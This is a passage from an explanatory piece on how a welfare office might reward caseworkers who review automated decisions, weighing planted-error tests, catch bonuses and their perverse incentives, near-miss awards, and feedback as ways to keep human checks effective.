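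But reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. According to earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Screeners also found projected items more often than the real items used in covert tests. A caseworker might similarly notice that planted files always have round income figures, and collect her bonus without checking anything else. The office could base planted errors on real mistakes found in old files, replace them regularly, and compare the catch rate with the results of a blind review of ordinary files.

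A bonus for real errors also gives reviewers an interest in keeping the system faulty. If the caseworker earns £1 each time she corrects a refusal based on old tax data, and she does this 30 times a month, repairing the data feed would cost her £360 a year. She might keep correcting the refusals one by one and write something vague in the log. Where reviewers enter some of the data themselves, as the Polish job counsellors did, a dishonest reviewer could even cause errors to catch them.

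The office can counter this by paying more for a report that leads to a repair than for the catches the repair would prevent. It could also stop paying for the same fault after the first few catches. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar reward. Participants tried to judge whether an AI assistant was right, and the researchers promised some of them £6 if a second AI assistant became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating their method. This kind of reward gives people a reason to share knowledge that others can use.

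Paying reviewers a bonus only for catching planted errors avoids the conflict, because repairing the system doesn't reduce the number of planted errors. But the bonus would reward catching only the kinds of mistake that the office has thought of.

### Credit and feedback without money

Participants in the other group of that experiment could not earn the £6. The researchers promised only to tell them if their method had worked and to add them to a pool of "super-contributors" for future studies. The first group could receive this recognition as well as the money, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the payment. An office could run the same comparison with two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers.

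Money could also crowd out other motives. Laux and colleagues report that reviews of earlier research consistently find that financial incentives improve performance on dull tasks, but their findings conflict on interesting ones. Deciding whether somebody gets help with the rent may not be dull in the way that labelling photographs is, and a caseworker who checks files because she cares about the applicants could start to check only as much as the bonus makes worthwhile.

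Recognition costs less than a bonus and leaves less to argue about. Some hospitals, for example, give awards to staff who report a near miss, a mistake that somebody caught before it harmed a patient. Unlike a bonus for catching errors, such an award mainly rewards people for reporting errors they have already caught. It may therefore work better in an office where caseworkers notice errors but keep quiet about them than in one where nobody checks. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because it can rise when staff catch more mistakes, report more of those they catch, or make more mistakes.

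Feedback alone is the least risky option, since a reviewer can't earn anything by manipulating it. It also has to come before any bonus, because a caseworker who gets a bonus without learning which overrides were right can't improve her judgment. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. A planted error followed by an immediate explanation trains a caseworker this way during her normal work. If she overrides a sound recommendation, she needs to hear about that too, or she will learn only to be more suspicious.
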